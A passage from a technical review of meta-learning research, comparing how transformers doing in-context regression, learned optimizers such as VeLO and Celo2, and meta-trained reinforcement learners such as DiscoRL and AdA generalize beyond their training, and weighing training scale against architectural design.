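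To generalize broadly, the transformers needed training tasks that were both numerous and varied. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every size. With too few tasks, the transformers memorized them. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they learned new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They transferred to the rest of the sphere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap. This generality meant losing an advantage of narrow training, which let transformers beat least squares when they had few examples because it had already narrowed down where w lay.

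In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) define breadth by the directions the training tasks cover instead of by area. For example, if tasks have 20 coefficients, half of the training tasks might use only the first five and leave the rest at zero, while the other half use only the next five. A task that uses all ten of these coefficients has zero probability in training. Kwon and colleagues nevertheless prove that a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention solves it, given enough examples.

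The proof depends on how this network estimates w. The network computes c, the average of y·x over the examples, which approaches w as examples accumulate. It then multiplies c by a fixed matrix learned in training to get its estimate. The best matrix keeps every direction in which the training tasks varied and removes the others, so it preserves all ten coefficients, in any combination.

Coefficients 11 to 20 do not. If the test tasks tilt out of the training directions by an angle θ, the expected squared error approaches q·sin²θ plus the noise, where q is the number of training directions. With q = 10, a tilt of 30 degrees gives an error of 2.5 above the noise, and a tilt of 90 degrees gives 10, which is no better than always answering zero. A six-layer GPT-2 (an early OpenAI transformer design) trained from scratch also behaved this way on both sides of the boundary.

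Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which seems too strong, because the training tasks set the boundary and adding tasks that use the missing coefficients would move it. Covering 20 directions takes far fewer tasks than filling a 20-dimensional space. The result therefore favors the scale reading when someone can list the directions, but nobody can do that for a mixture of route-finding, protein design and factory scheduling.

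Spanning the right directions isn't always enough either. Even a 15-degree cap spans all ten dimensions of its space, yet transformers trained on narrow caps failed outside them. This is probably because the tasks in a narrow cap all point roughly the same way, and an ordinary transformer can exploit that common direction as a shortcut. The tasks of Kwon and colleagues have no common direction, since w and −w are equally probable, and the network in the proof, in the form they analyze, has no way to build one in.

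The same analysis could explain why Kim and colleagues found shorter training plateaus when they mixed families of functions. If two groups of tasks share some directions, those directions receive twice the signal of the others because both groups train the network on them. The network learns the shared directions first, which raises a multiplier common to all directions and speeds up learning of the rest. A GPT-2 trained on two overlapping families also learned the shared part first.

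### A different kind of function

A bigger change is to replace the linear functions with another family. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then gave each model examples from the other two families. Each model kept fitting functions from the family it was trained on. When the model trained on linear functions was given enough examples of a quadratic function, its error came close to that of a linear model fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. It also reproduced the spike in error that linear regression shows when the number of examples equals the number of coefficients. More varied training within the original family didn't help.

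A general learned search would compare kinds of function as well as coefficients, and would stop fitting a straight line once the examples ruled it out. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on several families of functions did something similar. They tended to apply whichever training function gave a low error on the new task, which is at most a search through a fixed set of functions.

They also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, on an artificial task where it had to work out a random linear rule from examples and choose among ten labels. It scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, though it did much better when it could look up the answer among earlier examples. A GPT-2 trained on the task solved it. Llama-3-8B is small and old by the standards of 2026, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

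### The same functions at a larger scale

The main evidence for the structural reading comes from Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025). *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* distinguishes two standards. A network has in-distribution in-context learning if it predicts accurately when the functions and inputs come from the training distributions. It has distribution-independent in-context learning if it predicts accurately for every function in the family and every input, provided the examples are enough to identify the function. Least squares meets the second standard for linear functions. For example, it can recover a line from two exact points whether the slope is 0.5 or 500.

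A 12-layer transformer was trained on noiseless lines y = a + bx, with a, b and x all drawn between −1 and 1 and up to 41 points per line. In testing, x stayed in the same range but a and b were drawn from wider ones. The mean squared error was 9×10⁻⁶ when a and b stayed in the training range, 0.62 when their range was three times as wide, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Least squares stayed exact. Transformers trained on polynomials of degree two to six failed in much the same way.

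Some of the increase in error comes from larger labels, whose average square grows a hundredfold, from 0.44 to 44. As a share of that average, the error rises from 0.002% in the training range to 15% at three times the range and 65% at ten times. In relative terms, the pattern is more like a steep slope than the cliff Naim and colleagues describe, and even at ten times the range the transformer does better than always answering zero. A network that had learned least squares would show no such rise in relative error, because doubling every label in the examples doubles the least-squares prediction. The transformer's predictions grew more slowly than the labels.

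This result is consistent with the spherical-cap experiment, where transformers succeeded on tasks opposite to their training tasks, if training on a wide range of directions helps them generalize to new directions but not to new magnitudes. All the spherical-cap task vectors have length one, so labels on the far side of the sphere are no larger than those in training. When Goddard and colleagues changed the length, they reported successful transfer only to shorter vectors.

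Naim and colleagues trained another transformer on inputs between 0 and 1, and it also failed on inputs between −1 and 0. Those inputs are no larger in magnitude, so magnitude is not the only problem.

### Why the output has a ceiling

Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to final normalization, a standard step just before a transformer produces its output. This step limits how large the output can be.

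1. After its last layer, the transformer has a list z of d numbers, here 256. Normalization subtracts their mean and divides by √(s² + ε), where s² is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
2. The squares of the resulting numbers add up to d·s²/(s² + ε), which can never exceed d. As a vector, the list is therefore never longer than √d, or 16, however large z was.
3. The network then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Both stay fixed after training, so the length still has a limit.
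4. The output is a continuous function of this list, here a weighted sum, so it has a limit B too.

If the scales are 1, the shifts are 0 and the vector of output weights has length 0.25, the output always stays between −4 and 4. A line with a nonzero slope eventually passes any limit, so no transformer of this kind can follow it over all inputs. Similar normalizations earlier in the network don't have this effect, because each layer adds its result to its input and a large number can therefore bypass them unchanged.

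This proves that the distribution-independent standard cannot be met, but it does not explain the errors in the experiment. Naim and colleagues retrained the same transformer without final normalization, which removed the ceiling. It was just as accurate in the training range, but its error at three times the range was 0.63, about the same as the 0.62 with the ceiling. At ten times the range its error was 36, which is worse than with the ceiling. The network had never learned a rule that works at larger scales, so the ceiling was not cutting off correct answers.

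### Attention and the attempted repairs

They also suspect attention, the step that gathers information from the examples. For a new input, the network gives each earlier position j a score z_j and then a weight proportional to exp(z_j). If the highest score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, every other position gets at most e^(−Δ) times the weight of the top position. With 40 other positions, a gap of 5 guarantees the top position 79% of the total weight. A larger input stretches the scores, which tends to widen the gap. When the new input could be up to nine times as large as in training, the effective number of positions that the first layer used fell to about 1.8, so the transformer left most of its examples unused.

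But that measurement comes from a different test, which enlarged the new input and left the examples alone. The errors above come from enlarging the coefficients while keeping all inputs in their normal range. Naim and colleagues also tried spreading the attention more evenly, either after training or throughout, but that didn't help either. They tried several other forms of attention and two quite different designs as well. The table gives the mean squared error on lines for some of these.

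| Design | Training range | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Trained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| No attention and no final normalization | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

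The fourth design is the hardest to reconcile with the paper's explanation. It averages a summary of each example and passes the average to an ordinary network. It has neither normalization nor attention, the two suspected causes, yet it did worst of all. The cause of the failure is therefore more general than either. Training a flexible network on a limited range may not be enough to make it behave sensibly outside that range.

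The last design supports the structural reading much better. Its transformer sees only the inputs and turns each into 16 features, and a fixed ridge regression step then fits the labels. Doubling the labels therefore always doubles the prediction. The one-layer network in Kwon and colleagues' proof has the same property, because the labels enter only through the average c. In both cases the generalization to larger scales comes from the architecture rather than from training, but a person must know in advance which fitting method suits the problem.

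### Wider training ranges

On the scale reading, training on larger numbers should help. Naim and colleagues also tested this, drawing both inputs and coefficients from wider ranges with the same network and the same number of training steps. The error on coefficients up to 10 fell from 27 to 1.61 with training between −5 and 5, and to 0.49 with training between −10 and 10.

These improvements are large, but most of them come from moving the boundary outward. The transformer trained up to 1 had a relative error of about 2% at twice its training range, and the one trained up to 5 had about 4% at twice its own. Widening the range also reduced precision. At the edge of the training range, relative error rose from 0.002% for the first transformer to 0.3% for the second and 1.1% for one trained up to 10. Training between −100 and 100 failed, with errors above 2,000 even on small coefficients.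 Naim and colleagues do not count this failure as evidence of an architectural limit, since labels in that run could exceed 10,000 and targets that large make training itself difficult.

Longer training eventually stopped helping, even within the training range, and different schedules of polynomial degrees did not remove the failure. Dividing the labels in each prompt by their typical size, then scaling the prediction back, reduced the error far from the training range but raised the error within it to 0.10, more than a fifth of the average squared label.

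No experiment used a model larger than the main transformer, which has between nine and ten million weights by a rough count from its published dimensions. The only other sizes were smaller, with two layers of attention. The experiments therefore show that one small architecture fails on a stated kind of shift, and that wider training extends its range but makes it somewhat less accurate. They can't show whether this loss of accuracy would be smaller in a model a thousand times larger with training scaled to match, as the scale reading requires.

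The ceiling theorem holds at every size, but it doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. The ceiling rises in proportion to the length of the output weights, and training on larger labels encourages longer weights. The original transformer was trained on values no larger than 2. The one trained on values up to 10 kept its final normalization and still handled lines with values up to 20, with a typical error of about 0.7. Strictly speaking, even least squares fails the distribution-independent standard on a real computer, because every number format has a maximum value, which is 65,504 for 16-bit floating point. No one regards this as a serious limit on least squares, since that range covers most uses and more bits extend it.

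The ceiling matters even less for language models. They usually have the same final normalization, but it limits the scores they give to possible next tokens. Because they write numbers digit by digit, they can still produce numbers of any length their output allows, though they may get the digits wrong.

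## Learned optimizers: more meta-training against a better-designed update rule

The regression networks failed on numbers larger than those in their training, and learned optimizers have a similar problem with step size. A change to the weights that suits a tiny network may damage a huge one. Researchers have tried meta-training on far more tasks, and they have tried designing the update rule so that the learned part no longer controls step size. The second approach has worked better on large models so far, but it leaves more of the design to people, which makes the two approaches harder to compare.

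### Thousands of tasks

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, 2020) assembled about 6,000 small optimization tasks, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. They meta-trained optimizers on random subsets of these tasks and tested them all on the same held-out tasks. Optimizers trained on few tasks did poorly. Training on more tasks lowered the loss a lot and made the results more consistent from run to run.

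This is good evidence for scale, but the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. Outside that collection, the results were mixed. The optimizer diverged on small CIFAR-10 classifiers as their settings moved further from those in training, and it did slightly worse than Adam with a tuned learning rate on a 35-layer ImageNet classifier. Yet it could train new learned optimizers from scratch, a task unlike any in its training set, about as efficiently as Adam for 10,000 steps, after which its performance worsened. Architecture also mattered. When Metz and colleagues trained four designs on the same tasks, their new one reached the lowest loss.

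Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) then meta-trained VeLO with about a thousand times as many tasks and a hundred times as much compute, roughly 4,000 TPU-months. On 83 small test problems, VeLO without tuning beat every hand-designed optimizer for which they had tuned only the learning rate. But it fell behind a heavily tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. It also performed poorly on reinforcement learning, which its meta-training did not include, and on runs of 200,000 steps or more.

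In defense of the scale reading, VeLO had little meta-training on large models. Its performance began to slip at around 500 million parameters, and only a few of its training tasks were even 5% of that size. But meta-training on large models takes a lot of compute, because every example in the outer loop is a training run. It may also just move the limit beyond which the optimizer does poorly. VeLO was first meta-trained on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then fine-tuned on runs of up to 200,000. Its advantage faded as runs approached the new limit, much as the regression transformers trained on wider ranges still failed outside those ranges.

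### How Celo2 computes an update

*Celo2*, published in February 2026, took the other route. For each weight in the model it is training, the optimizer does the following.

1. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient. Each follows m ← βm + (1 − β)g, where g is the latest gradient. Three values of β (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999) give a short, a medium and a long memory. It keeps similar averages of the squared gradient, both for the single weight and for its row and column in the weight matrix.
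2. It divides each of these features, along with the gradient and the weight itself, by its root mean square (RMS, a measure of typical size) across the matrix.
3. A small network with two hidden layers of eight units turns the features into one number, the proposed change. The same network, which has only a few hundred weights of its own, handles every weight in the model.
4. For matrices, it orthogonalizes the proposed changes, which makes them about equally strong in every direction, so that a few dominant directions don't drown out the rest. This step comes from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer.
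5. It divides the result by its own RMS, so that the typical change is always 1.
6. It updates the weight by p ← p − ηΔ − ηαp, where Δ is the normalized change, η is the learning rate and α is the weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. The user chooses η and α, and also the schedule by which η rises and falls during the run.

AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, updates biases and other one-dimensional parameters. In language models it also updates the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers.

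Celo2 was meta-trained on small classifiers for four image datasets, with every image shrunk to 8×8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. It used less compute than VeLO's partly because its outer loop updated the optimizer every 50 steps, whereas VeLO's required a whole training run for each estimate of how to improve the optimizer. The difference in compute therefore overstates the difference in useful training.

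With a tuned learning rate, Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the classifiers it was meta-trained on. It also trained an image model on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in its meta-training. It matched VeLO's final loss there in about half the steps, even though VeLO had been meta-trained on ImageNet and on models of the same type. On three Atari games, Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower score.

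### Why normalize the output?

Suppose the small network outputs changes of 0.3 and −0.1 for two weights. Their RMS is 0.22, so normalization turns them into 1.34 and −0.45. If an unfamiliar model produces unusual features and the network outputs 3 and −1 instead, the RMS is 2.2 and the normalized changes are the same. In general, kΔ/RMS(kΔ) = Δ/RMS(Δ) for any positive k, so an error that multiplies all the outputs by the same positive factor does not affect the normalized changes.

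Without this step, the network would have to learn how large its output should be for every kind of model, which it could do only from tasks that cover the possibilities. Normalizing the inputs, as Lv and colleagues did for the 2016 optimizer, cancels a change in the overall size of the gradients, but the features can change in other ways that also make the output too large or too small. Output normalization therefore builds in a symmetry, as VSML does by treating all pixels equally.

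Normalization did not help the regression transformers in this way, because it capped their answers. Celo2 recovers the lost information through the learning rate η, but the best value still changes from model to model. It was about 0.00046 on a language model with 30 million parameters, 0.0002 with 124 million and 0.00002 with 1.3 billion. This 23-fold drop came from a search over learning rates rather than from anything Celo2 had learned.

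### Which ingredients matter

*Celo2* tests the effect of changing one ingredient at a time. Most of these tests use Celo2-base, a simpler version that applies the learned rule to all parameters and does not orthogonalize. The table gives its loss on the 30-million-parameter language model, with the learning rate tuned for each version.

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
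| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also outputs a size for each change | 3.900 |
| 4 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 16 hidden units per layer | 3.857 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |

Task augmentation makes the biggest difference in Celo2, about four times that of output normalization. It multiplies the starting weights of each training task by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which also changes the gradients. This makes the training tasks more varied and takes almost no extra compute. Random rescaling had also helped Lv and colleagues most. Celo2's largest single gain therefore comes from broader meta-training, although the overall result seems to favor design over scale.

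Augmentation still matters a lot after the inputs and outputs are normalized, even though both measures deal with scale, probably because it varies the size of a step relative to the weights. A step of fixed size is tiny for a network whose weights are 1,000 times larger and enormous for one whose weights are 1,000 times smaller. The learned rule is therefore trained on runs where the weights barely change and on runs that are close to diverging. That would fit with the observation that augmentation allowed higher learning rates afterwards.

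Output normalization helped only when it was present during meta-training. Adding it afterwards made the loss slightly worse. Making the network larger than eight units per layer didn't help, at least with the same small amount of meta-training. The rule did better when the network did not set the size of each change.

In tests on the 124-million-parameter model, adding orthogonalization to an already meta-trained Celo2-base lowered the loss, and including it in meta-training lowered the loss further. Using AdamW for the one-dimensional parameters also improved results. The learned rule doesn't need either addition to function, since Celo2-base was stable without them.

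### Who sets the step size?

VeLO does a much harder job than Celo2. It receives the fraction of the run completed and sets its own schedule, including warm-up and decay. Metz and colleagues found that its step sizes for different weight matrices could differ by a factor of a million. In Celo2, normalization gives every matrix the same typical step size before the learning rate is applied. Its language-model tests used a hand-written schedule and a search over seven learning rates and three weight-decay values.

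Some of Celo2's success on large models must come from this narrower task. Its predecessor, Celo, learned a schedule as well as an update rule and did not generalize to large models. *Celo2* attributes this failure to the learned schedule, which is plausible but unproven, since the two optimizers differ in other ways. VeLO's history also suggests that hand-designed parts help. Training a 100-million-parameter language model with VeLO often diverged until its developers added a small hand-written weight decay. VeLO also still requires the user to set the length of the run in advance. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) reports that results were sensitive to this number and that VeLO did not consistently win on a standard benchmark.

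The ranking can reverse when the optimizers are not tuned for each task. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, ran both this way on 12 small tasks. Compared with Adam at its standard learning rate, VeLO was 4.5% better on average and Celo2 was 6% worse. On one image model, Celo2 reached 16% accuracy, compared with 35% for VeLO.

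This result is a little unfair to Celo2. For the image and graph models, Choi and colleagues gave it a constant learning rate of 0.001, which is the top of the range Celo2's developers search and more than 20 times the value they found best for their ImageNet model. All the models also had fewer than seven million parameters, and VeLO does well on small models. But the result does show that VeLO's enormous training lets it choose reasonable step sizes on small problems without a search.

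Choi and colleagues' own optimizer shows that a tightly constrained design can achieve this with little compute. Its network sets only the weights on averages of past gradients and, within a limit, the size of the combined step. After less than one GPU-hour of meta-training, it was 5.3% better than Adam on the same 12 tasks, although Adam still updated the embeddings and output layer of the language models. Its transfer to large models is unproven. On a 110-million-parameter language model it tied with Adam, but both ended with a loss of 7.41, far worse than the roughly 3.5 the learned optimizer had reached on a model 25 times smaller, so neither seems to have trained the larger model properly.

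A comparison with Muon better isolates the learned part of Celo2. On the 124-million-parameter language model, one version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of the learned network instead of a plain running average of gradients. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were almost the same, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Using the learned network instead of the running average therefore made little difference to the final loss, and most of the performance in that test came from the parts people had designed.

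### A partly controlled comparison

A proper experiment would separately vary whether the rule normalizes its output, whether the network or a person sets the step size, and the number and variety of meta-training tasks. Every version would get the same tuning budget. The most informative missing case is Celo2's rule trained on VeLO's thousands of tasks. Another useful test would add an adjustable multiplier to VeLO's steps and check whether tuning the multiplier fixes the training of the 8-billion-parameter model.

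Nobody appears to have run the first of these. Celo2's meta-training was deliberately small. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, from an overlapping group, improves the meta-training but uses the same four image datasets. It cites lack of compute as the reason for not going further.

But it does contain part of the experiment. It compares Celo2 with an older learned optimizer, small_fc, which also applies a small network to each weight but neither normalizes nor orthogonalizes its output. Both were meta-trained on the same tiny tasks with random rescaling, and both got a tuned learning rate and a hand-written schedule. The table shows the accuracy of two ImageNet models trained with these optimizers.

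| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| small_fc with improved meta-training | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 with improved meta-training | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Having a person set the learning rate can't fully explain Celo2's success, because small_fc's learning rate was also set by a person and it did far worse. The design of the update matters too, though this comparison doesn't separate the effects of normalization, orthogonalization, and using AdamW for some parameters.

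In the fourth row, however, the improved meta-training brought small_fc from 32.1% to 75.2% on the vision transformer, almost level with the original Celo2, with no change to small_fc's architecture. The new method often restarts from a saved point late in an earlier run, so that the optimizer gets more practice at the stages where long runs go wrong. It also begins by training the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one (AdamW for small_fc and Muon for Celo2) and gradually switches to rewarding a lower loss.

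This took less than seven GPU-hours and no new datasets, so it is evidence for the structural reading, which also covers training methods. Imitation also brings human design into the optimizer, through its training instead of its formula. The benefit weakened as model size increased. The improved Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

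These results suggest that a better-designed update rule helps transfer to larger models and longer runs more than additional meta-training does, although the design also needs random rescaling, which adds breadth with little compute. They provide little evidence about what large-scale meta-training would add to a good design, because VeLO combined large scale with a learned schedule and Celo2 has never been meta-trained at that scale.

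### Descent and search

Celo2 seems to do well on the three tests for general learned search, but so does Adam, which has no learned parts. Both accept any goal that someone can write as a differentiable loss, both have worked on images, text and Atari games, and with both, more steps usually lower the loss.

The generality comes from the training procedure around the rule. A person writes the loss, backpropagation computes how each weight affects it, and a program repeats the update thousands of times. The learned network only converts a few gradient statistics into a change for one weight. It doesn't compare candidate solutions, and it can't improve a factory schedule unless someone first expresses the problem in a form that has gradients.

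Applying such a rule to a model a million times larger is also a smaller jump than it sounds, because the rule works on one weight at a time and receives the same kinds of statistics about each weight whatever the model's size. Larger models do still behave differently, as VeLO's failures show. By contrast, a network that had to search over whole plans would face longer inputs and more possible solutions as problems grew.

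*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* trains a network to choose which of several hand-designed optimizers, some of them gradient-free, to run next and for how long, rather than learning an update rule. After training on 100 mathematical test problems, the network beat every optimizer in its collection on 100 held-out problems at all but the smallest budgets, and it remained robust on families of problems absent from training. This is closer to general search, since the network decides how to look for a solution during the run. But it can only choose among search methods that people designed and cannot invent new ones.

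## Meta-trained reinforcement learners: more environments or richer ones

A learned optimizer receives gradients, which show how to reduce the loss. A reinforcement learning agent gets less information. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them, so it has to work out which actions helped. Because it also collects its own data, it learns nothing about actions it never tries.

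Researchers have meta-trained two kinds of system for this problem. A learned update rule trains a new agent in each new environment by changing the agent's weights, often over millions of steps. An in-context agent keeps its weights fixed and improves by using its memory of earlier attempts, sometimes within minutes.

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) compared a learned update rule, MetaGenRL, with an in-context agent, RL², in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*. They meta-trained both on a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and a lunar lander, then tested them on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. MetaGenRL trained new Hopper agents to an average return (total reward) of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, and 5 for RL². On the lunar lander, which was part of the meta-training,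 RL² scored slightly higher than MetaGenRL, 283 to 258.

They attribute the difference to structure. RL² stores its behavior and its learning procedure in the same weights, so it can memorize what to do in the training environments. MetaGenRL's rule can affect an agent only by updating it, and the rule has only about 15,000 weights, which limits how much it can memorize. But the test was uneven, because MetaGenRL's agents trained on Hopper for a million steps, while RL² could change only a 64-unit memory. Two environments are also too few to show how training on more of them would affect either type.

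### How DiscoRL works

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL is a much larger attempt to learn an update rule, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

1. An agent acts in its environment. At each step it outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance.
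2. A second network, the meta-network, reads these outputs together with the rewards that followed. It sets targets for the policy and the predictions.
3. The agent's weights change so that its outputs move toward the targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agent performs and adjusts the meta-network so that its targets lead to better agents.

An older rule from some of the same researchers, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), shows how targets become updates. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, write its update as

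Δθ ∝ π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − α · ∇KL(y ‖ ŷ).

Here θ is the agent's weights, π(a|s) is the probability the agent gave to its chosen action a in situation s, and y is its prediction. The learned network supplies π̂ and the target ŷ, and α is a constant. A positive π̂ makes the action more probable next time, and a negative one less probable. In REINFORCE, a classic hand-designed rule, π̂ is the sum of the later rewards, but a learned rule can calculate it from any of the network's inputs.

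Step 4 is possible because the agent's update is differentiable. Suppose an agent has one weight, currently 0, and performs best when the weight is 1. The meta-network sets a target of 0.4, and the update moves the weight halfway there, to 0.2. Differentiating through the update shows that a slightly higher target would have left the weight closer to 1, so the outer loop changes the meta-network to set higher targets in such situations. DiscoRL does this in parallel for hundreds of agents, which share one meta-network but each have their own environment.

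Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions carried information that standard algorithms don't track, such as whether large rewards were coming and how random the policy's choice of actions would soon be.

### From 57 environments to 103

Oh and colleagues first meta-trained a learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it on those games reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This score was higher than that of any earlier rule, including the hand-designed ones. But it isn't evidence of meta-generalization, because the rule had been meta-trained on the same games.

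Disco57 also did well on ProcGen, a set of randomly generated games, and DMLab-30, a set of first-person 3D tasks, though neither was part of its meta-training. Oh and colleagues then added both to the training set, bringing it to 103 environments, and meta-trained a new rule, Disco103. They tested the two rules on three games that neither had trained on: Crafter (survival), NetHack (dungeon exploration) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Disco103 did better, and it also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in meta-training.

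This supports the scale reading, but the step from 57 to 103 environments also added two new kinds, one of them in 3D. Another of their experiments kept the number at 57 but replaced the Atari games with grid-worlds, small boards on which an agent moves around collecting objects. The resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. Some of that gap is expected, since Disco57 had trained on Atari, but the result shows that sets of 57 environments can differ greatly in how useful they are for training.

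Structure also plays a large part in DiscoRL. The meta-network receives only the agent's outputs and the rewards, not the raw observations, and it applies the same weights to every action. It can therefore be used unchanged in a game with different images or a different number of actions. Oh et al. credit this design for some of the transfer. VSML's built-in symmetry made it robust in a similar way.

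The grid-world experiment partly separates the two explanations. Its meta-network had the same built-in symmetries and still produced a weak rule, so the symmetries are not sufficient. To test whether they are necessary, someone would have to use the same 103 environments to meta-train a network that receives raw observations, and nobody appears to have done so.

### When more environments don't help

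In MetaGenRL, adding training environments did not always help. The table gives the average return on robots and landers absent from meta-training. In each row, the larger training sets contain the smaller ones, and the sets of four add two walking robots, Walker and Ant.

| Tested on | Trained on one environment | Trained on two | Trained on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,366 (lander) | 4,160 (lander, Hopper) | 3,106 |
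| Hopper | 2,717 (lander) | 2,363 (lander, HalfCheetah) | 2,452 |
| Lunar lander | −62 (Hopper) | 18 (Hopper, HalfCheetah) | −148 |

The rules trained on four environments never did best, even though their meta-training used twice as many agents. The results vary a lot between runs, particularly on the lander, so they are better evidence that the extra environments didn't help than that they did harm.

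Kirsch and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The training settings may have needed retuning for more environments, or the rule may have been too simple to benefit from them, since it doesn't take observations as input and so can't easily distinguish between environments.

That second explanation seems to conflict with the view of DiscoRL's designers, who regard the same restriction as an advantage, but both could be right. A rule that never sees observations can't depend on their format, but it also can't adapt to the environment unless it gets information about it in some other way. DiscoRL's meta-network receives a rich set of predictions that the agent has made from its observations, while MetaGenRL's rule receives little more than the actions, the rewards and an estimate of future reward. This difference may be why DiscoRL could make use of more environments, though nobody has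 tested that directly.

### Five levels against sixty-four

Jackson and colleagues studied the number of environments and their content separately. They meta-trained LPG on grid-worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. First they varied only the number of randomly generated levels, up to 1,024. More levels gave better results overall, and the correlation was significant on three of the four games.

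Then they tried five hand-designed levels. Meta-training on these five worked better overall than meta-training on 64 random levels, and on one game, Asterix, it worked better than using all 1,024. Each of the five poses a recognizable difficulty. In one, the board has 169 squares and only two objects, worth +1 and −1. Touching either ends the episode, and the agent has only 50 steps, so it rarely gets any reward to learn from. In another, an episode lasts up to 2,000 steps and the objects keep reappearing, so the agent has to work out which of many actions paid off. Randomly generated levels rarely contain such features. Placing walls at random, for instance, hardly ever produces a long maze.

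The number of levels matters, but a hundred more random levels may add very little that the first hundred lacked. The five levels reflect their designers' knowledge of what makes reinforcement learning hard, much as Celo2's update rule reflects its designers' knowledge.

Jackson and colleagues also found a way to select useful levels automatically. For each level, they train one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, a hand-designed algorithm, and compute

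regret = (return of the A2C agent) − (return of the agent trained by the learned rule).

High regret means that the level is solvable but the learned rule handles it badly. Levels chosen this way gave better transfer than the same number of random ones. When the selection ran throughout meta-training, the resulting rule beat ordinary LPG on 39 of 57 full Atari games and lost on 17. Both rules remained well behind the best hand-designed algorithms.

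Measuring regret against A2C worked better than measuring it against a perfect player or PPO. Comparison with a perfect player probably worked worse because it selects levels that are hard for any learner. For PPO, one reason Jackson and colleagues give is that LPG's formula can represent A2C but not PPO, so comparison with PPO may select levels that LPG can never learn to solve. The architecture therefore partly determines which environments are worth adding.

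### An agent that adapts within minutes

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) meta-trained an in-context agent called AdA on a far larger scale than RL². Its tasks take place in XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Each task combines a landscape, objects, a goal and production rules. For example, a rule might be that when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent sees the world through a camera and receives the goal in a simple artificial language, but some or all of the rules may be hidden from it.

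AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every trial, but the agent's memory carries over. In its first trials AdA tries out combinations of objects, and once it finds one that works, it repeats that combination more efficiently. On 30 new hand-written tasks, its scores rose over successive trials about as fast as those of human players. It also kept improving when given up to 13 trials, though it had trained on at most six.

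This is closer to search than anything the image and regression networks did. AdA tries candidate solutions, keeps the ones that earn reward, and can take a new goal at run time if the goal language can express it. But all its tasks take place in one world with one set of controls. Its candidates are actions in that world, so each trial gives it new information as well as more time to compute. The experiments don't show whether AdA compares plans internally before acting.

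Two of AdA's failures are informative. One was on a hand-written task in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. Humans solved it, but AdA didn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and the Bayesian account predicts failure on tasks with almost no weight in training. Training on more tasks of this kind would presumably help.

The other failure may come from the objective. AdA is told how many trials it will get, and a good planner with eight trials might spend the first one exploring, even if that meant less immediate reward. AdA's score in the first trial was almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. The Adaptive Agents Team point out that their training may have discouraged giving up early reward to explore, because it rewarded every trial and discounted later rewards. It is also possible that such exploration is seldom worthwhile in XLand.

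### Larger models need richer worlds

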